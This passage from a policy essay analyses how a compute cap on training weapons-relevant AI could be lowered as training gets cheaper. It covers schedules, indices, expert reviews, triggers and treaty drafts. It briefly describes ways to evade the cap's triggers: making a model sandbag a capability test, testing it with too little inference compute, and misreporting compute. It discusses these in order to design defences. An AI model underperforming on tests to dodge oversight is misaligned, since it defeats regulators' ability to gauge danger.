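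Training a model takes skill as well as chips. Even the skilled and well-funded attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could not have built gpt-oss from scratch, and a novice who needs an AI's help in the laboratory is unlikely to have the skill to build one at home. It is more likely that one skilled person will train a model on a few chips and publish it, so a regulator should worry more about the most able owners of small clusters than about the average owner of a gaming computer. Fewer people pose that threat, but one success would be enough to undo the cap.

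### If the fall slows on the way down

The table assumes that the rate stays the same over a thousandfold fall in required compute. The best reason to doubt this is that Gundlach's team found that some inventions save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If the same is true of future inventions, each will save less as the required compute falls toward a home computer's level.

Suppose that the rate is r₁ until the required compute reaches some level S, and r₂ after that. The time becomes

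t = log(R/S) / log r₁ + log(S/H) / log r₂

If the required compute starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and falls 10-fold a year (r₁ = 10), it reaches S = 10²³ FLOP in two years. If the rate then drops to 3-fold a year, it takes 3.1 years in total for the requirement to fall to what one H100 can do in a year, compared with 2.5 years without the slowdown. If the rate instead drops to 1.3-fold, the rate at which small models have been getting better at storing obscure facts, it takes 6.4 years, and the last 3-fold reduction takes more than twice as long as the first 100-fold reduction. The date therefore depends heavily on how training methods improve between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and the published rates provide little evidence about that range in particular.

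The experiments behind the scale argument don't settle the question either. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that they used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per run, so conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP required extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The compute a home computer can supply is closer to the tested range, but it is still about ten thousand times what the largest run used.

Better data and distillation may not depend on scale in this way. Ho observes that models kept improving over the preceding year although training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data explains this more easily than inventions that need large training runs. Some very small models have also improved quickly. Epoch AI's comparison of models that fit on one gaming card lists Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, with a score of 9 on the Artificial Analysis index. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek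 released in May 2025, trained on the reasoning of its much larger R1, scored 42. On graduate-level science questions, the Llama model scored 30% and the DeepSeek model 61%.

A regulator should not read too much into scores like these. Hunyuan 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 61% on the same science questions, matching the strongest commercial models of autumn 2024. On MMLU-Pro, which tests broader knowledge, it scored 52%, while those models scored in the mid-seventies. It may know less than they do, or Tencent may have tuned it to the first test, which Epoch AI warns that makers of small open models often do. The comparison also holds the number of parameters fixed, not the training compute, and a small model can still use a lot of compute if its training run is very long.

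Progress can also speed up. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by an estimated 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at 3-fold a year, and that another invention of this size could come with little warning. At r = 10, such an invention would bring every date in the table forward by about ten months. In simulations with artificial data, the method behind Epoch AI's 6-fold estimate detected a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two to three months. That would help a regulator, but the method follows the most capable models, so it might take much longer to detect a breakthrough that mainly helped small training runs.

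I would not be right to pick one date from all this, and neither would a regulator.

### What chips cost

The projection so far holds the hardware fixed. What people can afford also changes, and if the operations a fixed budget buys grow by a factor g each year, then

t = log(R/H) / log (r × g)

Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6-fold over seven years in the GPT-2 example, which gives a g of about 1.3. At r = 10, the fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to what one H100 can do in a year then takes about 2.3 years instead of 2.5. At r = 3, where software improves more slowly, the fall takes a full year less.

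Since early 2025, however, gaming graphics cards have become more expensive. The Next Web reported that Asus and Gigabyte, two large graphics card makers, raised prices twice in 2026, blaming a shortage of memory chips for the first increase. Asus refused to fill one customer's order for an RTX 5090 at $4,429, and the same card later sold for $4,982. By September, a standard RTX 5090 cost $5,090 (TechSpot, *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*, 2026).

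Tripling the price cuts the number of operations a fixed budget buys to a third. This delays the date by a little under six months at r = 10 and by a year at r = 3. The higher price doesn't affect cards that people already own. A regulator would be unwise to count on the shortage lasting, since prices this high give chip makers a strong incentive to build more memory factories.

### Running a model at home

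Home computers will be able to run weapons-relevant models well before they can train them. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one RTX 5090 could run models matching the world's best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be somewhat longer because models are tuned to tests. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

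Hardware that can run a model may be far too slow to train it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, is on Epoch AI's list of models that can run on a single gaming card, yet training it took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The same card would need more than twenty years to repeat that training.

Limited memory widens the gap. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, and CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090* (2026) calculates that it can hold a model with 14 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or one with 32 billion at 8 bits. Qwen 3.8 27B, which nearly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, would therefore fit at 8 bits. Training a model further takes three to four times as much memory as running it, because the chip also has to hold the corrections it is computing. At 16 bits, one card can therefore train a model with only about four or five billion parameters. Someone with several cards can divide a larger model among them, but exchanging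 data between the cards slows training below the speeds assumed above. The dates for gaming cards are thus more likely too early than too late.

Forecasts that seem to threaten the cap are often about running models rather than training them. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 would offer the capability of GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026, and he called the estimate conservative. He expects this to come from a new, more efficient model, which somebody will probably train in a data centre. The yearly fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues found is also for running models, so it should not be used as a value of r in the formula.

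Altering an existing model also takes much less compute than training a new one. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models that are already public, so their treaty sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models made before it took effect. One H100 would need about three years to reach that limit, but useful changes can take far less compute. The extra training that taught a 7-billion-parameter model facts from encyclopedias took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of MIRI's monitoring threshold.

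Once a developer releases a model above the capability line, or a thief leaks one, a gaming card may be able to run that model or a smaller one distilled from it years before the card could train a comparable model.

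## Choosing a rule and a legal procedure for lowering the cap

A regulator needs a rule for when to lower the cap and by how much, and a law that lets the cap change quickly enough to follow the required compute down towards the level of a single chip. The cap could follow a schedule fixed in advance, track the measured catch-up rate, or change whenever a technical body reviews it. It could also drop each time a model reaches the capability line with less compute than before, or start so low that it needs few changes, with a lower threshold for monitoring.

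Setting the cap too high is harder to correct than setting it too low. A cap that is too low holds back useful work until somebody raises it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute used by ordinary business and academic projects with the compute needed for several kinds of misuse, and concludes that limits low enough to stop misuse of small models would significantly disrupt the ordinary projects. If the cap is too high, somebody can train a weapons-relevant model, and nobody can reliably undo that. According to *The Closing Window*, the parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The cap should therefore always stay below the compute needed to train a weapons-relevant model, by a margin that depends on the rule for lowering the cap.

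### A schedule fixed in advance

A law could set the cap at C₀ and divide it by a fixed factor s every year, making it C₀ / sᵗ after t years. If the true catch-up rate is r, the cap after t years is (r/s)ᵗ times its proper level. Suppose the legislature chooses s = 10, Ho's best guess for r. If the true rate is 60, the cap is 6 times too high after one year and 36 times too high after two. If the true rate is 3, the cap is 3.3 times too low after one year and 11 times too low after two.

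Setting the initial cap C₀ below the required compute R delays the point at which R falls below the cap. A margin m = R/C₀ lasts log m / log(r/s) years, so a tenfold margin under this schedule lasts about fifteen months if the true rate r is 60, and more than three years if it is 20.

A schedule needs no data after the first day, so developers cannot slow it by hiding or misreporting anything, and they can plan years ahead. They can still lobby for a small s before the law passes. If the cap drops tenfold every 1 January, a developer also has good reason to rush a large run through December, and the resulting model stays legal. A cap that falls a little every day removes that incentive, since tenfold a year is only about 0.6% a day. The law would then have to state which day's cap governs a run that takes months. If it is the first day's, a three-month run can finish at 1.8 times the cap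 then in force. Using the last day's cap is safer, and a developer can work it out from the published schedule before starting.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A schedule that lowers the cap over time answers part of her objection, but it relies on a guess about how quickly training will get cheaper, and following the schedule does not reveal when that guess is wrong.

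The regulator has to keep testing lawful models to notice whether the cap is falling at the right rate. If the cap falls at the catch-up rate, the best lawful model should neither improve nor get worse. If the cap lags by a factor of 6 each year, the best lawful model improves by about 0.30 units a year on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues fitted, which is more than half the pace of the unrestricted frontier. If the best lawful model gets worse each year, the cap is falling too fast.

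### An index tied to measurements

Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed threshold that regulators update from a dynamic one that changes automatically according to a rule. Their examples of dynamic thresholds are one equal to the compute of the largest training run at any time and one set ten times below it. Both would rise as the largest training runs grow. A rule for a weapons cap would instead have to track the least compute needed to train a model with a fixed capability, and nobody seems to have published a draft law or treaty that contains such a rule.

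An appendix by Ho and colleagues describes a suitable measurement. It resembles Scher's method of drawing lines through the models trained with the least compute, except that it sorts models into narrow bands of capability and tracks how training compute falls within each band.

It is much safer for the law to set the cap at a fixed fraction of the latest estimate of the required compute than to divide the cap by the latest measured rate every year. Dividing by the rate makes errors compound. If the measured rate is 8 and the true rate is 10, the cap will be 1.25 times as high as it should be after one year and about twice as high after three. With a fixed fraction, an estimate that is off by a factor of two makes the cap off by a factor of two, and the next good estimate corrects it.

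Averaging over past data also delays cuts to the cap. Suppose the required compute has been falling 3-fold a year, the rate rises to 10-fold, and the index always uses the fall over the previous twelve months. The cap falls too slowly during the first year. After that it falls at the right rate but stays about 1.8 times too high, because the index never corrects for the first year's shortfall. If a single invention cut the required compute 7-fold, the cap would at first be about 7 times too high and would take a full year to catch up.

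An effective cap cuts off the data behind the index. Once nobody can lawfully train a model above the capability line, the regulator can no longer observe how quickly such models become cheaper to train. It has to measure the rate among weaker models and assume that the rate is the same at the line. Some abilities also appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. If a weapons-relevant skill appeared as suddenly, a steady trend among weaker models would not reveal it in advance.

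Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes an international laboratory called MAGIC, the only place where anyone could lawfully train models above the cap. Miotti wants it for research on controlling advanced AI, but it could also measure how much compute a weapons-relevant model requires, by training models up to that capability with the best known methods. The laboratory would then hold the models that the cap is meant to prevent, so the measurement is worthwhile only if the laboratory is very hard to steal from.

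Developers could distort an index by reporting more compute than they used. Their methods would look less efficient, and the cap would fall more slowly. They cannot report more compute than the cap allows, which limits the distortion, and records from the chips would expose it. Keeping the most efficient models out of the sample is easier. This would become apparent when a model from outside the sample, perhaps a leaked or foreign one, turned out far more capable than the index predicts for its compute.

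### Periodic review by a technical body

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call regular meetings of an expert panel a "low-tech method" of keeping a threshold up to date. Suppose the panel sets the cap exactly at the required compute each time it meets. If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, the cap is rᵀ times too high just before the next meeting, T years later.

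| Time between reviews | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Three months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Two months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Heim and Koessler want regulators to review their thresholds at least every couple of months, and more often if progress accelerates. On these figures, that is often enough to keep the error within a factor of two, even at the fastest rate.

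The table assumes that the panel has fresh data and that its decision takes effect at once. If the data are L₁ years old and the decision takes L₂ years to become law, the error grows to r^(T + L₁ + L₂). With quarterly reviews, data three months old and six months of legal procedure, the exponent is one year, so at r = 10 the cap is again ten times too high. Frequent meetings achieve little unless the law also lets decisions take effect quickly. A panel can compensate for the delay by setting the cap lower than it currently needs to be, but this restricts lawful developers more than necessary.

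Unlike a formula, a panel can exercise judgement. Heim and Koessler list several developments that might justify a slower fall or even a rise, including better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how many malicious actors want to use AI. They think regulators should be free to correct even a dynamic threshold. A panel can weigh these developments, as well as secret intelligence and laboratory trials.

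Relying on judgement also lets lobbyists influence the decision. They can press for friendly appointments or ask for one more study. The cap stays the same until somebody acts, so every postponement weakens it as weapons-relevant AI takes less compute to train. Postponement is at least easy to see, because a date passes without a decision.

The European Commission's handling of its own threshold shows how easily that happens. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief governments in September on plans to update the number. In February 2026 the review was among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update. At r = 10, a weapons cap left unchanged for the little over eight months between the first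 report and the last would end up about five times too high.

### A cut when a cheaper model crosses the line

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model needed. They would use a broad set of capability tests, because tests for particular dangerous skills can miss unknown dangers. They also want a substantial safety margin until testing improves. A weapons cap targets a known danger, so a test close to the capability line is a better trigger, with broad tests as a second check.

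Suppose a model trained with F operations reaches the threshold for weapons-relevant capability. Reaching it therefore takes at most F operations, and the rule resets the cap to F/m for some margin m. With F = 5 × 10²³ and a tenfold margin, the new cap is 5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule needs only a test score and a verified compute figure for each declared model, and unlike a yearly review, it responds to a breakthrough immediately.

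A rule that lowers the cap in response to a dangerous model takes effect only after a developer has lawfully trained one. If the developer has already published the model, the new cap comes too late to contain it.

A warning line set below the capability line partly solves this problem. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, 0.39 units corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute. If a model trained with 10²² FLOP reaches a warning line 0.39 units below the capability line, reaching the capability line probably takes about 10²³ FLOP. The regulator then has about a year before 10²² FLOP is enough if r = 10, or about seven months if r = 60. The conversion is rough, since a 25% error in the slope would change the tenfold difference to about 6-fold or 22-fold.

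A developer can avoid setting off a trigger by making the model do badly on the test, which Heim and Koessler call sandbagging, or by testing it with too little compute for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold laws and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference, the running of a finished model. The regulator therefore needs to run the test itself and give the model ample compute for each answer.

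If no model has triggered a cut for two years, either progress has stopped or people have hidden it, and the rule provides no way to determine which. Inspectors could get some evidence by rerunning parts of declared training runs and testing the results. Several treaty proposals already include this kind of audit.

### A low starting cap with a monitored threshold beneath it

The regulator can also set the cap far below the best estimate of the required compute and accept the drawbacks. How long the cap lasts depends on the same logarithm as before. If the required compute is 2 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026 and falls 10-fold a year (the low estimate), a cap of 10²² FLOP lasts about sixteen months without any change. If it is 10²⁵ FLOP and falls 3-fold a year (the high estimate), the same cap lasts more than six years. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would last two years under the high estimate but is already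 five times too high under the low one.

The margin is easy to overestimate, because improvements made after the main training run could use up a tenfold margin on their own. Heim and Koessler cite research in which such improvements were worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, and they suggest that regulators add a buffer of about an order of magnitude for future ones.

Developers must declare every run between the monitored threshold and the cap, so the regulator can test the resulting models and see how fast small runs improve. The threshold also gives the regulator warning. Suppose it is a hundred times below the cap, and the compute needed to train a weapons-relevant model falls by a factor of r each year. Once a run at the cap can produce such a model, it takes another log 100 / log r years before an undeclared run can. That is two years at r = 10, a little over four at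 r = 3, and about thirteen months at r = 60.

Developers would mostly try to weaken this rule through its exceptions. A cap low enough to last would also obstruct hospitals, drug companies and universities, which will ask for exemptions, some of them for work in biology. The rule can also fail if a regulator treats a cap that was safe at the start as permanent. Rising scores among the declared models would be the sign of this failure.

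### Combining the rules

No single rule covers the weaknesses of the others, but a schedule and a review work well together. Suppose the cap falls 10-fold a year by default and a technical body corrects it every three months. If the compute needed to train weapons-relevant AI actually falls 60-fold a year, the cap is only about 1.6 times too high just before a correction, compared with 2.8 times under quarterly review alone. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the cap is about 1.4 times too low. If data and procedure add nine months of delay, the cap becomes 6 times too high at the 60-fold rate, compared with 60 times under review alone.

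The default matters most when the technical body does nothing. If the cap changes only after a review, a missed meeting in effect loosens it, because the compute needed to train weapons-relevant AI keeps falling. With a default decline, the cap keeps falling too, and anyone who thinks it is falling too fast has to persuade the body to act. A regulator who wanted to err on the low side could choose a default of 20. Raising the cap should also take a larger majority than lowering it, since a cap that is too high does much more harm than one that is too low.

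Starting with a low cap provides a margin to cover the remaining delay, and a trigger at a warning line handles sudden inventions between reviews. No rule for lowering the cap can remove the fiftyfold uncertainty in how much compute weapons-relevant AI requires today. But that uncertainty stays the same size until better measurements shrink it, whereas the error from a bad schedule grows every year.

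### What the treaty drafts provide

Most proposals for international AI agreements set low compute thresholds and leave the procedures vague. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found initial thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, all below the 10²⁶ used in American reporting rules. Many of these thresholds would trigger oversight rather than a ban. Tolga Bilge's draft, for instance, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it outright above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

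*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) comes closest in its wording to a falling weapons cap. The draft states that dangerous AI "will require fewer computing resources over time". It bans systems above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and requires regulation above a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. The parties would meet to review the moratorium threshold one year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year after that. They would also negotiate to create an agency that could adjust both thresholds, or lift the moratorium if the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

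The clause on revising thresholds doesn't specify a rate of decline or a voting rule. Until the agency exists, the yearly meeting is the main safeguard, and at r = 10 the cap can become ten times too high between meetings. *Taking control* keeps the 10²⁴ figure and the yearly discussion among governments, and gives MAGIC the job of setting and updating the number. At one point it warns that a threshold set "too low" would let others build human-level AI, when the danger is a threshold set too high. Because this mistake is easy to make, a legal text should state that better training methods are a reason to lower the cap.

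The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed. Under it, a technical body led by a Director-General proposes changes to the thresholds. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

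*Article IV*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of the same draft, with the same numbers but different procedures.

| Draft | Ban above | Oversight above | Who changes the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | Governments at a yearly conference, later an international agency |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of older models) | 10²² FLOP | The Director-General for thirty days, then the United States and China together |
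| If Anyone Builds It | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training) | 10²² FLOP | A Technical Secretariat |

Thirty days is fast enough for almost any catch-up rate. The weak point in the draft by Scher and colleagues is that an emergency cut expires after thirty days if either government withholds its approval, and the cap goes back up. For a weapons cap, a cut should stay in force unless both governments vote to reverse it.

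The two versions also differ on whether a declared run can start without explicit approval. *Article IV* lets a run go ahead if the agency has not answered within thirty days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They would also restrict monitored runs to methods on an approved list, which would slow the spread of new efficiency gains among lawful developers. *Article IV* requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council to exempt uses such as medical technology, whereas Scher and colleagues let the technical body grant exemptions, subject to a veto. Because medical models may overlap with weapons-relevant biology, the stricter two-thirds vote suits a weapons cap better.

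The limit on further training needs its own calculation. Further training typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For gpt-oss-120b that would be under 5 × 10²² FLOP, so a limit of 10²³ FLOP would permit nearly all further training of that model. A regulator would have to estimate how much further training would make the best published model weapons-relevant. That amount can fall much faster than the compute needed to train a weapons-relevant model from scratch, because it drops every time somebody publishes a better model.

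Delay before a treaty begins also reduces the margin. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after drafting. At r = 10, a cap written into the draft would be 10 to 100 times more permissive by then. Drafters could avoid this by starting the cap's default decline on the day they write it instead of the day the last government ratifies the treaty.

Work published in 2026 has focused on whether governments could enforce a lower cap. *The Closing Window* concludes that the threshold must fall once dangerous models can be trained below it, but gives no rate or schedule. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine eight proposals and ask at what threshold each enforcement measure stops working, which they call its breaking point. They expect inspections of declared facilities and tracking of new chips to keep working as the threshold falls, and searches for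 hidden clusters to fail first. A technical body could use their method by publishing, with each cut, a list of the measures that still work at the new level.

### Powers in existing law

The European Commission already has the legal power that a falling cap would need. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires it to keep the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold up to date by delegated act, a procedure for changing a detail of a law without passing the whole law again. Article 97 grants this power for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews it automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Either body can also block an individual act within three months, or six if it extends the period. At r = 10, meaning the compute needed to train a weapons-relevant model falls tenfold a year, that compute would fall 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in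 six.

This is quick by the standards of legislation, but the power is better suited to raising the threshold than lowering it. The clause ties the threshold to the state of the art, so the Commission would find it hard to justify a cut to a hundredth of the frontier. Everyone pressing for a change expects a higher number. Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supports a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their model is risky. The clause also counts better hardware as a reason for an update, though cheaper chips do not lower the required compute. A weapons cap would need a separate clause that refers to a fixed capability and leaves out hardware prices.

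California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still covers models at the frontier. Here too, the threshold is expected to rise. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass another bill to change the threshold. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency update its threshold, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

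The American federal threshold shows that the legal instrument matters as much as the updating clause. Biden's 2023 executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions for reporting "as needed on a regular basis", a broad power that could be used quickly. But a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and when Trump revoked this one, the power to update ended along with the threshold. A falling cap has to outlast several elections, so it should be based on a statute or a treaty.

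### Treaties that tighten without renegotiation

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, began with a schedule for halving production of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years, and the parties can then adjust the schedule for chemicals that the treaty already controls. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries that vote. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production of the main chlorofluorocarbons in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

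Adding a new chemical is harder, because it takes an amendment that each country must ratify. A compute treaty could draw the same distinction, treating a lower cap as an adjustment and a new kind of limit, such as one on inference, as an amendment.

Its timetable is too slow to copy, however. A proposed adjustment must circulate six months before the meeting that votes on it, and an approved one normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Even with ideal timing, the process takes a year, during which the cap becomes ten times too loose at r = 10. The ozone treaty could tolerate this delay because atmospheric chemistry did not change from year to year. A compute treaty would have to put the default decline into its original text and use adjustments only to correct the rate.

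The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for its schedules, the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. A member proposes a change, and the treaty's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change, members have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change takes effect 180 days after approval, so the process takes about a year. If somebody objects, all the members decide at their conference.

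Members first used it successfully after attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy in March 2018 with a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not list. In November 2019 the conference added such agents to the strictest schedule, by consensus and with Russia's agreement. These were the first additions since the treaty entered into force in 1997, and they took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. At r = 10, a compute cap would drift almost 180-fold in that time.

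The gap mattered less than those dates suggest, because the convention prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The Salisbury agent was therefore illegal before it was listed. A compute treaty could similarly forbid training any model above the capability line, however little compute the training takes. Miotti's draft has a clause of this kind for human-level AI. Inspectors could not enforce such a clause in advance, but it would make it illegal for a developer who had found a method that needed much less compute to cross the line in the months before the cap was lowered.

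## Slowing the fall by restricting research on algorithms

Every rule for lowering the cap responds to the catch-up rate, but governments could also try to reduce that rate. If the required compute stopped falling, the cap could stay where it was. Even a partial slowdown would give governments much more time. If the required compute falls 10-fold a year, it takes two and a half years to drop from 10²⁵ FLOP to what one H100 can do in a year, compared with about fourteen years if it falls 1.5-fold a year.

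This is why the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as training above 10²⁴ FLOP. They argue that AI improves through both more compute and better methods, so progress would continue if only compute were limited. They worry that the steady yearly fall in the compute needed for training would eventually make home computers dangerous, and also about sudden inventions like the transformer, which gave a 7.2-fold saving. The next big invention might get far more out of the compute spent on running or further training a model, which a cap on training runs would mostly not cover.

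On three of the four measures of progress that Epoch AI examined, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Scher and colleagues also consider approaches to AI other than deep learning, which trains large neural networks. If one of these succeeded, it would probably need far less compute, and no cap designed for neural networks would work. They think much more efficient methods must exist, because people learn from far less data than today's models do.

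### What the draft would forbid

The draft restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or greatly reduce the compute they need. It also restricts research on training a model across many small sites, on better AI chip manufacturing, and on more efficient chip designs. A Research Controls division would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone abroad do it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal, and the draft encourages it.

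A weapons cap would need a different list of restricted research from the draft's. More efficient chips do not lower the compute required, though they make a secret cluster cheaper and easier to hide. Better data does lower it, and probably accounts for most of the recent gains, but the draft's list does not mention datasets. Officials could read "methods for training" broadly enough to include the choice of training text, but then they would be deciding who may publish a collection of web pages. The exemption for drug discovery is also awkward, because that field produces some of the data that would teach a model the biology a weapons cap is meant to keep out of reach.

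The draft's most practical tool is a list of approved methods. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would submit all its code and training data, and inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on the list. A developer who had found a better method could not lawfully use it at that scale, and trying to would reveal that somebody had done restricted research. The list does not apply below 10²² FLOP. If a weapons cap fell to 10²² FLOP and the monitored threshold did not change, no lawful run would be large enough for inspectors to check.

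Even a perfectly enforced ban on algorithms research would not immediately stop the fall in the compute needed for training, because developers could still combine published methods in new ways and train small models on the outputs of existing stronger ones.

### Checking what researchers do

Research is harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count, because it can consist of a few people thinking. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured by how few people are essential to it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only some hundreds of people are critical to building frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

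Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields. They could also track where these people work and place auditors inside risky organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a model for offering people work as well as threatening penalties.

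The draft also relies on whistleblowers. It would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation against them or their families, and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues expect some people inside a secret project to be frightened of what they are building.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the mix of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". By the draft's own account, a secret effort on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

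These problems are worse for a weapons cap. The few hundred critical people are those who can build a frontier model, but many more can improve the training of a small one. Whistleblowers would also find violations harder to recognize, because thousands of graduate students work on making small language models cheaper to train, and a colleague would have little reason to find such work alarming.

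### How much a cap slows research by itself

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might reduce the catch-up rate even without a ban on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this with historical data. Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty draft, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two strong open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in all the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

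Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors did not have to train a model to show that the result was unchanged, although some needed a short test on thousands of chips. Among the other 27, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips.

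Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under various limits. The first and fourth rows of the table give the paper's estimates, and the other rows are counts from its list.

| Limit on an innovation's experiments | Innovations that fit within it |
|---|---|
| The compute used to train GPT-2 | About half |
| 10²² FLOP (MIRI's monitored threshold) | 24 of 36 |
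| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | All 36 |
| 8 H100s | About half |
| 16 H100s (MIRI's limit outside declared buildings) | 15 of the 23 with known hardware |

Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and the same reasoning suggests that American export controls on chips will not do much to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Barnett's conclusion applies even more strongly to the kind of cap discussed here, because it limits a single training run, while Barnett's figures add up every run in a paper. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which one RTX 5090 could repeat in a little over a day.

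Thirteen of the 36 innovations do not lower the required compute. They perform mathematically equivalent operations more efficiently, which mainly saves time and memory. The other 23 are more relevant to a cap on operations, and 12 of them took less than 10²² FLOP to develop. The result is a little weaker for these 23, but it still suggests that a cap would not stop research.

The published figures leave out failed experiments, which may use a lot of compute, and often leave out later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. They also leave out the earlier research that each paper built on, anything developed secretly by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all training after pre-training. A cap could therefore slow research more than the table suggests.

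Researchers short of compute would also adapt by running smaller experiments and abandoning bad ideas sooner. Barnett thinks strong caps could push them towards innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small training runs. This would be bad for a weapons cap because such innovations, unlike those that help only large runs, bring the compute needed to train weapons-relevant AI closer to what a home computer can supply.

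The cap may have more effect later. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation, leaving out those that need almost no compute, will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps near those levels could then start to slow progress. A weapons cap would reach them sooner, because it falls while the compute used per innovation rises. If the cap falls 10-fold a year and the compute per innovation grows 2.5-fold, the ratio between them shrinks 25-fold a year.

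To slow research, a government could limit the total compute each researcher may use, which is what Barnett's analysis models. One example in the paper is a budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month, enforced through cloud accounts or counters built into chips. A single H100 can do more than twice that in a month, so such a rule would affect nearly every university laboratory.

### Publication, trade secrets and distillation

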